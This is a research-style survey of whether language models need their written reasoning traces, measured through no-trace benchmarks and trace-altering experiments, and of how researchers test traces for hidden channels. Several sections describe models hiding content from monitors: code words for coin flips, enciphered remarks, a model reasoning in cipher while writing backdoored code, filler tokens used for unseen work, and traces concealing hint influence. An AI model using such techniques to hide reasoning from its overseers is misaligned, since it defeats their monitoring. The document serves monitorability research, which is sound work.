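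Traces have become more valuable over the same period. On software tasks where models can write out their reasoning, earlier research found the horizon doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as without written reasoning. Redwood Research says the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the improvement since then has come from written reasoning. So the set of tasks that models can do only with a trace has been growing, even though they can now do some easier tasks without one.

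Direct ability is also growing much faster than network depth. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of conventional transformers rises by about 22% a year, which would double it in three to four years. If that is right, added depth can't explain most of the growth in a horizon that doubles every year. Models must be using their depth better, doing more work in parallel, or relying on knowledge that saves them some steps.

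### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the old tests

Extending the trend gave a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to have passed the first figure already and may have reached the second. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its direct answers on 37 of the benchmarks. These are some of the scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
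|---|---|---|
| GSM1k (grade-school word problems) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne (who believes what) | 59% | 99% |
| Predicting test cases for code | 54% | 98% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Astra had a different system prompt, which told it to answer from immediate recall, and it gave one answer per question, while GPT-5.5 gave eight. The prompt could explain some of the 38-point gap on competition maths, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

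Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks. A curve fitted to nearly perfect results has no clear point where it crosses 50%, so Astra's time horizon is hard to estimate. On the short-answer tests, the fit gave 2.5 hours, with an interval that ran far beyond the longest tasks in the set. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. They think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which they say agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes on maths.

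One reader asked what justified the assumption, since the fitted curve didn't predict it. The researchers replied that the curve is not very informative when the model gets almost everything right. They also pointed out that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones. That seems reasonable for tasks that take days, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary and affects the result. The median estimate is 1.1 hours with one imaginary benchmark at 2 hours, but 16 minutes with twenty starting at 2 hours.

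A horizon of 19 minutes also sounds more reliable than it is. In the fitted model, the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}},$$

where h is the horizon and s sets how quickly success falls off. For Astra, with the imaginary tasks included, h is 18.7 and s is 0.554. The curve is so shallow that the chance of success is 59% at 10 minutes and reaches 80% only at 1.5 minutes.

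The type of task matters at least as much as its length. Astra's horizon across benchmarks ranges from about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. People often need minutes to get through material that a model takes in all at once, while KenKen requires trying possibilities and backtracking. A single figure in minutes is therefore a poor guide to which questions a model can answer without a trace.

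### Seven steps of arithmetic

Counting dependent steps avoids the need to know how long a problem takes a person. *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*, another post from September 2026, uses 19 evaluations, most of them with freshly generated puzzles. It combines the results into an index on which every 10 points doubles the odds of solving a problem. Astra scored 31 points higher than the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which makes its odds about 8.6 times as high. On a problem that Fable solves 30% of the time, Astra would have a 79% chance.

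The author also measured how many steps each model could do in sequence. A problem can need fewer sequential steps than it has operations. For example, (2 × 3) + (4 × 5) has three operations but needs only two steps in sequence, since the multiplications can happen at the same time. By contrast, ((2 + 3) × 4) + 5 needs three, because each operation uses the previous result. In the longer problems, the author changed the running value slightly after each step and counted the steps where this changed the final answer.

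Astra got half of the problems right at about 7.2 arithmetic steps, while Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so at about 4.1. Astra's figure is an average across tasks on which its performance varied considerably. On chains of conditional rules, it handled about a third more steps than the author's model predicted, and on nested arithmetic it handled 30% fewer. When each step required recalling a fact, Astra managed only 3.6 steps and Gemini 2.8.

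One of the puzzles is a small state-tracking task. The model starts with the number 12 and applies six rules in order, such as "if it is even, halve it; if it is odd, add 5". Which half of a rule applies depends on the previous result, so the model can't skip ahead. The values are

$$12 \to 3 \to 8 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1 \to 10.$$

Astra immediately gave the correct answer, 10, on its only attempt, while the next 35 models on the index all got it wrong. The author chose the example for that reason, so it represents the hard end of the test, not a typical question.

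The wording of a question can also let a model do more computation. Astra managed 4.2 steps when the prompt was a short program that repeated one calculation in a loop, and 5.5 when the prompt wrote out every repetition as separate lines of code. The calculation was the same, but the longer version gave the model more tokens to process before it answered.

### Whether looping explains the jump

The author thinks Astra probably did so well because it is a looped transformer, but says this is unproven. Press reports have described Astra that way. The main evidence in the scores is that Astra is far ahead on tasks that need many steps, whether in sequence or in parallel, but only about level with the best models on obscure facts. This is roughly the pattern one would expect, because running the same layers twice would add computation without adding room to store knowledge.

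A reply to *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought* suggests instead that OpenAI may have trained Astra intensively on artificial puzzles with checkable answers, which would have made the benchmark's puzzles familiar. An older architecture might then have done just as well. The original author would be surprised if OpenAI had done this for Astra but not for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't show the same pattern. But the author also left out a task about following a chain of pointers, because both models did suspiciously well on it and might have trained on it. Such training may have contributed to Astra's perfect score on the similar lookup task.

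Tests on small open models with loops were too noisy to settle the matter, and OpenAI's disclosures about depth don't settle it either. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research thinks the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. That would be a large change by recent standards, but far smaller than reasoning in hidden states would allow.

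The cause matters for forecasting. If looping produced the jump, developers could add more loops, and direct ability could rise much faster than the old trend. If training on puzzles produced it, the jump may be smaller on ordinary work. Under either explanation, the scores are consistent with the finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

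### How the measurements could be wrong

A model could score well when answering directly because it remembers the answers. Redwood Research acknowledges that its benchmarks include some factual recall, so its horizon does not measure reasoning alone. The step counts deserve more weight because they come from freshly generated puzzles, which rule out memorised answers, though not practice on the same type of puzzle. For an overseer, a remembered answer and a calculated one have the same consequence, because the model didn't need the trace in either case. Memorisation matters more when someone uses the score to predict how the model will do on new problems.

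Ruling out concealed reasoning is harder. Outsiders can use Astra only through OpenAI's servers, and no setting turns its reasoning off completely. The testers chose low reasoning effort and told the model to begin with the final answer, and one of them also showed it examples of direct answers. They then checked OpenAI's reported count of reasoning tokens. In one set of about 71,000 responses, with and without filler text, the count was always zero. The tester who ran the 19 evaluations also confirmed that the bill matched the visible text and looked for reasoning written out in the answers. These checks make ordinary hidden traces unlikely, but they rely on OpenAI's own counts and can't detect extra loops inside a forward pass, which produce no tokens.

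The human times are probably the weakest part, because many are a language model's guesses and few of the benchmarks have tasks that take people a long time. The step-count study gave up on time horizons as its main measure for these reasons. Still, a horizon based on estimated times ranked the models in much the same order as the index, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the number of minutes.

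Other sources of error, such as models being unused to answering immediately, make their ability to work without written reasoning look lower than it is, and filler tokens can raise scores on some tasks. Redwood Research therefore describes its horizon as a lower bound on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. It does not claim that current models hide their reasoning, and some models write out steps they don't need.

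### What is left of the gain on easy problems

GSM1k's problems resemble those in GSM8K, so its scores are a close substitute for the missing frontier figure on grade-school maths. GPT-5.5 gets 84% of them right without a trace, so it can gain at most 16 points from one. Astra can gain at most 3, compared with the 54 points Qwen-2.5-32B gained on GSM8K. Astra can now comfortably solve a four-step problem like the one about Mrs Lim's milk before it writes anything.

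The same is probably true of short state-tracking tasks. Nobody seems to have tested Astra on the object swaps without a trace, but four swaps among five people is fewer than the 7.2 steps it manages in arithmetic. Most other frontier models manage 4.1 steps or fewer, so that puzzle would be close to their limit, and a trace should help noticeably. Sixteen swaps would be too many for any of these models to follow one at a time. A model could still answer directly if it had learned to combine swaps in pairs, so a long list makes it likely, but not certain, that the trace is necessary.

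Reasoning traces could raise scores much more on competition maths, by up to 61 points for GPT-5.5 and 23 for Astra. But Astra still solves about three quarters of these problems without a trace, and it needs one for the rest, if it can solve them at all. To find out whether a model needed its trace for a particular problem, a monitor has to give it the same problem again and make it answer directly.

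## Why a hidden-channel question presupposes an accuracy gain

A model that gets a question right both with and without a trace did not need anything in that trace, including hidden content, to answer it. A search for a hidden channel should therefore begin with tasks where the trace raises accuracy. This argument applies only to hidden content that helps with the task a researcher is measuring, and even then it needs some corrections.

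### The argument in five steps

1. Suppose a trace contains a hidden channel that helps the model answer. Then there are questions that the model gets right because of the hidden content and would otherwise get wrong.
2. Taking away the whole trace takes away the hidden content too.
3. Accuracy should therefore fall when the model has to answer directly.
4. If accuracy stays the same, there is no gain for any channel to explain, open or hidden.
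5. So a test for hidden content that helps the model answer should begin with tasks on which the trace raises its accuracy.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, build this condition into a measurement. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. They give the same trace to two models. The Receiver may know the code because it wrote the trace, while the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. Both models answer at once, with and without the trace, and the *steganographic gap* is the difference between their gains:

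$$\Delta = \text{gain}_{\text{Receiver}} - \text{gain}_{\text{Sentinel}}.$$

In one test, researchers trained a model that was tracking coin flips to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The traces raised that model's accuracy by 52 points. A model that had not learned the code words gained only about 4 points from the same traces, missing 92% of the benefit.

For another experiment, they chose GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and coin flips because traces help on all three. They write that the gap would be "trivially zero" if the Receiver gained nothing from the trace. By their definitions, it could also be negative if the trace helped only the Sentinel, but it could not be positive.

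### What a trace adds when the question already fixes the answer

It is hard to define what it means for a trace to contain information about the answer. Let X be the question, Z the trace, O the model's output and Y the correct answer. In the problem about Mrs Lim's milk, X contains every quantity the model needs, and 616 is the only correct answer. X therefore determines Y, so Z cannot make Y more certain given X.

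In the information theory that Claude Shannon founded, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Here it is zero, so the information that the trace adds is

$$I(Y;Z \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X,Z) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

By Shannon's measure, no trace for a well-posed maths problem is informative, even if it raises accuracy by 80 points. This is because the measure is defined for a reader with unlimited computing power, who could work out an answer such as 616 from the question alone.

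*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure of the information a reader with limited computation can use. One example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the opponent's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decrypting them makes the plans usable without adding information.

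Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. A method that gives the true answer a probability p pays a penalty of −log p, and H with the subscript V is the average penalty of the best method in the set. The usable information that a trace adds is the fall in this penalty:

$$I_V(Z \to Y \mid X) = H_V(Y \mid X) - H_V(Y \mid X,Z).$$

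If V contains every possible method, this is the same as Shannon's measure and the result is zero, but with a more limited V it can be large. Suppose a model gives the right option on a four-option question a probability of 0.25 when it answers directly and 0.9 after its trace. The penalty falls from 2 bits to about 0.15, so the trace has added about 1.85 bits of usable information about an answer that the question already determined.

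When a language model answers directly, V contains only what the model can work out in a few forward passes. The trace for Mrs Lim's problem already contains the intermediate results 50, 200 and 176, so the model has only one multiplication left to do. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about data processing in general, which creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

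Anwar and colleagues extend the definition so that any score can replace the logarithmic penalty. If the score is accuracy, usable information is the expected rise in accuracy from having the trace. The accuracy gain therefore estimates how much usable information a trace holds for the model that wrote it. This estimate can differ from the true value because the definition assumes the best method in V. That method can always ignore a misleading trace, so usable information is never negative. Real models can't always do this, which is why GPT-4o lost 23 points on the artificial grammar task.

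How much a trace helps also depends on the model reading it. When the same team showed traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 3-billion-parameter one, the smaller model gained more from the plain text because it had done worse without it. *REV* (2022), a method for scoring written explanations, gives no credit to an explanation that only restates the question with its answer. Such a trace would help a weaker model that read it, even though the model that wrote it must already have had the answer.

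### Whether the output depends on the trace

Another quantity, I(Z;O | X), measures how much seeing the trace Z helps someone predict the output O if they already know the question X. To estimate it, a researcher can sample several traces for one question and compare how likely each output is after its own trace with its average likelihood across all the traces. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer Y, so a high value doesn't mean that the trace makes answers more accurate.

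Two invented cases show how far dependence and accuracy gain can come apart:

| Case | I(Z;O \| X) | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| On a yes/no question, half of the traces argue for yes and half for no, and the model always follows its trace. Its direct answers are guesses. | 1 bit | 0 points |
| On a maths problem, the model always writes correct steps and gives the right answer. Its direct answers are always wrong. | 0 bits | 100 points |

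In the yes/no case, the trace fully determines the answer, but the answer is right only half the time, no better than guessing. In the maths case, the output never varies, so the trace can't help predict it, even though the model would fail without the trace. I(Z;O | X) depends on how outputs vary across the traces a model writes, whereas measuring the accuracy gain requires removing the trace.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use this quantity to work out when reading a trace can help a monitor. The monitor wants to predict an attribute of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. They call the attribute Y, but it is A here because Y already stands for the correct answer. If A depends only on the question and the output, then

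$$I(Z;O \mid X) = I(Z;A \mid X) + I(Z;O \mid A,X).$$

Neither term on the right can be negative. So if the output doesn't depend on the trace, the trace holds no information about A beyond what the question provides, and even a perfect monitor gains nothing by reading it. They also prove a limit on how much the trace can raise a perfect monitor's accuracy:

$$\text{rise} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;A \mid X)}.$$

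With 0.02 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the limit is 20 percentage points.

Dependence is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of monitoring. A trace might determine only the names of a program's variables, in which case all of the dependence would be in the last term of the sum and the trace wouldn't help anyone spot a cheat. The dependence may also take a form that people can't read. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) warn in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a model could develop a private code between its traces and its outputs without changing its outputs overall.

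In the information-theory paper, Anwar and colleagues add that a necessary trace meets the condition. A post-hoc rationalisation can meet it too, since text that justifies an answer also predicts it. But their claim about necessary traces holds only if the model's outputs vary. In the invented maths case, the trace is necessary, but the dependence is zero because the model always gives the same answer. A perfect monitor loses nothing there, since it can predict that answer without the trace.

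### Dividing up an invented gain

Suppose that a model takes a test under four conditions and gets these invented scores:

| What comes before the answer | Accuracy | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | |
| Filler tokens | 45% | 5 points |
| The model's trace, paraphrased | 88% | 43 points |
| The original trace | 90% | 2 points |

The total gain is 50 points. Filler tokens have no content about the question, so the simplest explanation for the first 5 points (10% of the gain) is the extra forward passes. A paraphrase changes the wording of the trace but is supposed to keep its plain meaning, which would account for the next 43 points (86%). The last 2 points (4%) depend on the original wording, so they are the part that a code in the wording could explain.

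A drop of two percentage points in accuracy is weak evidence that paraphrasing has an effect. On a test of 200 questions, the model might have got seven right only with the original wording and three right only with the paraphrase. If paraphrasing had no effect, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.34 by McNemar's test.

The parts add up to 50 because each is a difference between neighbouring rows, but each may have more than one cause. A paraphrase may drop a legitimate step, so some of the last 2 points may come from plain content. It may also preserve a hidden signal that lies in the trace's choice of facts rather than its wording, so some of the 43 points may come from the hidden channel. Anwar and colleagues raise both problems in their steganography paper, and both occur in experiments on real traces.

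Extra passes and content can also work together. If a version of the trace with the same meaning in a tenth of the tokens scored 75%, the extra passes in the original trace would seem to be worth 15 points. With filler, they seemed to be worth only 5, perhaps because the model had nothing useful to process in those passes.

Now suppose that the model scores 90% both with and without its trace. The gain is zero, so the share of it due to hidden content would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Gemma4-31B, for example, scored the same with thinking on and off. *SyntaxBench* interprets this as a sign that the trace adds "no decision-relevant information", but the model was so close to the maximum score on these tasks that they could hardly have shown a gain.

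A paraphrase could still lower the score in this situation, say from 90% to 80%. In theory, hidden content in the original might have offset the effect of misleading words in the trace, but it is more likely that the paraphrase introduced mistakes. Either way, the model could have scored 90% without writing anything, so any hidden content gave it no ability it otherwise lacked.

### Gains and losses can cancel

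Average accuracy can stay the same even when reasoning traces change individual answers. If traces correct 20 answers out of 200 and make 20 others wrong, the gain is zero, but hidden content could still account for all 20 corrections. Step 4 is therefore wrong if "accuracy" means the average over a whole test.

Reasoning turns correct answers into wrong ones often enough to matter. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) examines errors that models made only with thinking switched on, in some cases after a correct first intuition. These errors include over-analysis, misapplied rules, false facts and indecision. In *BrainBench*, thinking helped in some categories and hurt in others, so an average over them would hide part of both effects.

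The theory allows for such losses. Average usable information can't be negative, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative for a single case. If a misleading trace lowered the right option's probability from 0.25 to 0.1 in the four-option example, its usable information would be about −1.3 bits.

Applying the argument to individual questions repairs it. A researcher can run each question many times with and without a trace, then keep the questions that the model usually gets right with a trace and usually gets wrong without one. The traces for these questions are the ones to search for hidden content, even if the average gain on the test is zero. Some questions will have been selected by chance, so the researcher needs fresh runs to measure the gain on them.

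### A trace can sway answers without improving them

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, studied eight open models, mostly on multiple-choice questions where earlier work had found little benefit from a trace. They asked each model for an answer before its trace and again afterwards. Distilled models, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, changed their answer 65% of the time. Instruction-tuned models changed theirs only 25% of the time but were often just as accurate, so how much a model relies on its trace is a poor guide to its accuracy.

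They also added hints to the questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular, randomly chosen option. When a hint changed the model's answer, they tracked the model's confidence in the new answer through the trace. In some distilled models, confidence rose as the trace went on, even though the trace never acknowledged using the hint. The trace was steering the model towards the hinted option, but a reader could not have learned why from the text.

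This limits what an overseer can conclude when reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, though it doesn't refute the argument, which concerns hidden content that helps a model answer correctly. A trace that pushes a model towards a biased answer may leave accuracy unchanged or lower it, as happened when GPT-4o's reasoning led it to wrong answers about the vehicles.

To find this kind of influence, researchers have to test whether the answer depends on the trace separately from whether the trace improves accuracy. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares accuracy with and without a trace. To test dependence, it then takes 50 correct responses for each model and dataset and replaces the trace with an ellipsis or with a flawed version that implies the opposite answer. Dependence and accuracy gains probably often occur together, since *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found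 that models followed errors in a trace more often on tasks that were harder for them.

### Content that serves another purpose

A trace could contain a message unrelated to the question, such as a note to another copy of the model. Removing the message would not change the model's accuracy on the question.

Anwar and colleagues show that the steganographic gap depends heavily on the task used to measure it. They took traces for GSM8K and MMLU-Pro and, in some of them, inserted remarks suggesting that the model knew it was being evaluated. They then enciphered the words with Rot13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet but leaves digits unchanged. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original question, because the numbers were still readable, but when the task was to detect the remarks, it rose sharply as they enciphered more of the words.

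In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a secret input activates. They measured how often a model could recover the secret input from the trace, not whether the programs worked. A model without the trace would presumably have almost no chance of naming that input, so there was a gain to explain when the task they measured matched the purpose of the hidden content.

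The argument therefore works for any purpose a researcher can name and score. The team suggests testing for a set of purposes based on specific threats, but that still misses any purpose nobody thought of. It also misses hidden content that takes effect only after the test, which they consider their method's main security weakness. An unchanged maths score is no evidence against either possibility.

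### The words may carry nothing

A trace can raise accuracy without containing any channel. If filler tokens alone had raised the hypothetical score from 40% to 90%, the trace might help only by giving the model room to compute, and in that case it would contain no message to decode.

Usable information assumes that V stays fixed, but extra tokens enlarge it, because they let the model compute more before it answers. Write V+ for the larger set and U for the accuracy of the best method in a set. The gain then has two parts:

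$$\text{gain} = \big[U_{V+}(Y \mid X) - U_V(Y \mid X)\big] + \big[U_{V+}(Y \mid X,Z) - U_{V+}(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The first bracket is the value of the extra passes, and the second is the usable information in the trace. With the invented scores, the extra passes are worth 45 − 40 = 5 points and the usable information is worth 90 − 45 = 45, if the filler score fairly measures what the extra passes can do alone. An ordinary accuracy gain is the sum of the two, so it overstates the usable information whenever extra passes help by themselves.

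*Conditional probing* (2021) uses a similar control to study what a network's internal activity contains. One probe receives some baseline information plus the activity under study, and the other receives the same baseline plus zeros, which serve the same purpose as filler tokens. The difference between their scores measures what the activity adds.

Extra forward passes can't explain every accuracy gain, because fixed filler text adds passes but carries no intermediate results. When a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, a model that can't guess or remember the answer has to write intermediate results into the text, though perhaps in a form that people can't read.

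A gain is therefore a good reason to look for a hidden channel, but it doesn't show that one exists. Without a gain, researchers can rule out only a channel that helps with the measured questions. To find out whether a 50-point gain comes from extra computation, readable steps or a hidden code, they have to alter the trace.

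## What in the trace produces the gain: experiments that alter it

Researchers test what a reasoning trace contributes by changing one thing about it and measuring the effect on the answer. They have cut traces short, put mistakes in them, reworded them, replaced them with filler and swapped them between problems. Each change tests a different explanation of the accuracy gain. In maths, most of the evidence suggests that the gain comes from the readable content of the steps, although some recent models also gain from filler alone.

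### Four changes to one model's traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran four of these experiments on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The model wrote 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences, and chose an option after each trace.

The first two tests looked for post-hoc rationalisation, in which a trace justifies an answer the model had already reached. The researchers cut each trace after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from the part before the cut. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences probably didn't affect it.

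They also had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued the trace from there. In one question, 30% of a group own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2% of the group. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the cut or the mistake could fall.

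| Test | Direct | With a trace | Gain | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | +15.3 | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | +1.0 | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | +3.8 | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 12% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | +4.4 | 11% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | +2.7 | 7% | 15% |
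| ARC, hard part | 88% | 90% | +2.3 | 5% | 11% |
| ARC, easy part | 96% | 96% | +0.8 | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its trace far more on some tests than on others. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC.

Reliance on the trace was only loosely related to the accuracy gain. LogiQA had the second-most changed answers, but accuracy rose by just one point, so the traces corrected only slightly more answers than they made wrong. On HellaSwag, the model relied on its traces about as much as it did on MMLU, but they lowered its accuracy.

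The mistake test probably understates how much the model relies on the trace. The model may keep its answer because it ignored the trace or because it corrected the mistake as it continued. Some of the inserted sentences also contained no mistake, though Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% contained a plausible one.

To test whether extra space explains the gain, they replaced the trace with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace the model had written for that question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tests, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Wei and colleagues had used only enough dots to match the length of an equation, so this result answered the objection that their experiment used too few.

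In the fourth test, another model that couldn't see the question paraphrased the first part of the trace, and the original model finished it. The end of the trace was left unchanged because the last sentences almost always state the answer, which any fair paraphrase would repeat. Accuracy stayed close to the original on nearly every benchmark. But the trace had added less than 5 points on seven of the eight, so information encoded in the wording could have explained very little there. AQuA was the only benchmark with a substantial gain that paraphrasing could have removed.

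Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On sums of two to sixteen numbers, larger models changed their answers less often, and each model changed its answers less often on easier sums. This is consistent with models relying less on written steps once they can do the problem without them.

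### Rewording the traces a model learns from

In 2025, researchers tested whether the wording of traces matters in a model that gains much more from chain-of-thought reasoning. They took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a version saved partway through training) and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model on the paraphrases and another on the original traces. If the original wording contained hidden steps that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

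The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH. Two controls show that the model still needed a trace. A copy trained to leave its trace empty did poorly, and so did a copy trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which had many extra forward passes but no working.

If a trace is reworded while the model is using it, the model may do badly just because the text no longer looks like its own. Training on paraphrases avoids this problem. In an exploratory test, asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks lowered its MATH accuracy by 7% without any paraphrasing, so a similar fall after a paraphrase would be poor evidence that the trace contained a code.

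The paraphrases were far from perfect. In one published sample, the model correctly works out that a trigonometric function equals −2 and stops to check its calculation, but the paraphrase changes this to a statement that the result is wrong. The model trained on such traces learned to repeatedly declare its own steps wrong and start again. Its accuracy held up anyway, which makes the finding more convincing, since these flaws would be expected to lower it.

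The researchers also deleted words from the traces at random, using a weaker base model. Removing 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and removing 20% lowered it much more. The loss was about the same for original and paraphrased traces, so it isn't evidence that the original wording held anything extra. They call these results ambiguous because badly damaged text may be hard for a base model to imitate.

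The main result is good evidence that hidden content in the wording contributed little to this checkpoint's performance on MATH. It doesn't cover other tasks, and a model with more training might behave differently. Anthropic has reused the method in later system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), including the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Any paraphrase test can go wrong, because the paraphraser may leave encoded content in place or damage the plain meaning of the steps.

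### Filler that helps some recent models

The models that Wei and Lanham tested gained nothing from dots, but some newer ones do benefit from filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. The models saw ten solved examples and had to answer immediately. In the filler condition, the same sequence of about 200 tokens, the numbers from 1 to 100, stood between every question and its answer.

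| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Change | Multiplication, without and with filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0% | +11.2 | 71.8 → 81.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7% | +10.7 | 96.0 → 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2% | +8.7 | 61.0 → 65.8% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7% | −1.8 | 70.6 → 77.9% | +7.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4% | +1.5 | 42.2 → 39.2% | −3.0 |
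| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0% | −2.9 | 99.3 → 99.2% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7% | −1.3 | 69.6 → 69.2% | −0.4 |

Each condition used 1,000 problems, so for a model that gets about half of them right, a change of three or four percentage points could be chance. The gains for Claude Opus 4.5 are much larger than that. GLM-5 and the two Qwen models gained nothing from counting on either task.

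The largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues report is also the least reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7% to 91.7% on the arithmetic. But some models write out their working even when told not to, especially on harder problems, and the researchers discard those responses, which leaves problems that are easier than average. When asked to count before answering, Opus 4.6 wrote explicit reasoning in roughly 90% of its responses, so its score was calculated from the small fraction that remained.

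Opus 4.5's results show how much this can distort a score. Under one set-up, it wrote out its reasoning in 61% of its arithmetic responses and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the researchers started its answer for it, the problem almost disappeared and the score fell to 57.0%, which is the figure in the table. They couldn't do this for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 because the companies' interfaces don't allow it.

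An obvious explanation for the real gains is that the model works on the problem during the extra forward passes. The effect of the filler's position supports this. Placing a repeated word after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score by 8.9 points, while placing it before the question raised the score by only 1.6. Each token in a transformer can draw only on the text before it, so the model can't work on the question during filler that comes before it.

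However, space does not seem to be all that matters. If it were, any filler of the same length should work about equally well, but when Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, colours and animal names, the results varied with the model, the task and the number of solved examples. Counting helped Opus 4.5 the most. It did not help Qwen3-235B on multiplication with ten examples, although some other fillers helped a little. With animal names, Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 90.6% to almost zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs.

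A masking experiment further weakens the extra-computation explanation. The researchers ran Qwen3-235B on multiplication with no solved examples and blocked the filler tokens from receiving any information from the text before them, including the question. The model could still use both the question and the filler when it produced its answer.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
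| Counting | 60.9% |
| Counting, cut off from the question | 60.7% |

The model can't have used the filler tokens in the last row to work on the question, yet nearly all of the gain remained. In another run, which started from a lower score of 41.8%, accuracy was 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with the filler cut off. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or that moving the answer further from the question may help.

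This may not hold for Opus 4.5, whose gains were about three times as large and which outsiders can't test in the same way. Even Qwen3-235B may use filler for computation on other tasks. When it had to count the variables in a piece of code, with a list of animals as filler, a simple classifier could identify the right answer from the model's activity over the list up to 70% of the time. Without filler the best figure was 57%, and chance was 20%. The information was therefore present, but the model may not have used it.

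Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help a model with a second task. They told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of any odd product. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other multiplications didn't fall. For two harder rules, filler made no significant difference. So filler can help a model do work that a reader of the text wouldn't see, though it helped only a little here.

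Filler helps much less than real reasoning steps. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 11 points from filler on arithmetic, while the open reasoning models tested by He and colleagues lost more than 50 points on competition maths when filler replaced their traces. The tasks and models differ, but Baherwani and colleagues also report that gains from filler are small compared with gains from written steps on the same problems. When they trained Qwen3-235B to do hidden work, it mostly learned other ways to earn its reward, which suggests that hiding useful reasoning in a trace is harder than hiding a message there.

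### Shuffled steps and copied numbers

If a model uses each step to compute the next, the order of the steps should matter. He et al. tested this by shuffling finished traces before the model gave its answer. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the tokens did as much harm as erasing the trace.

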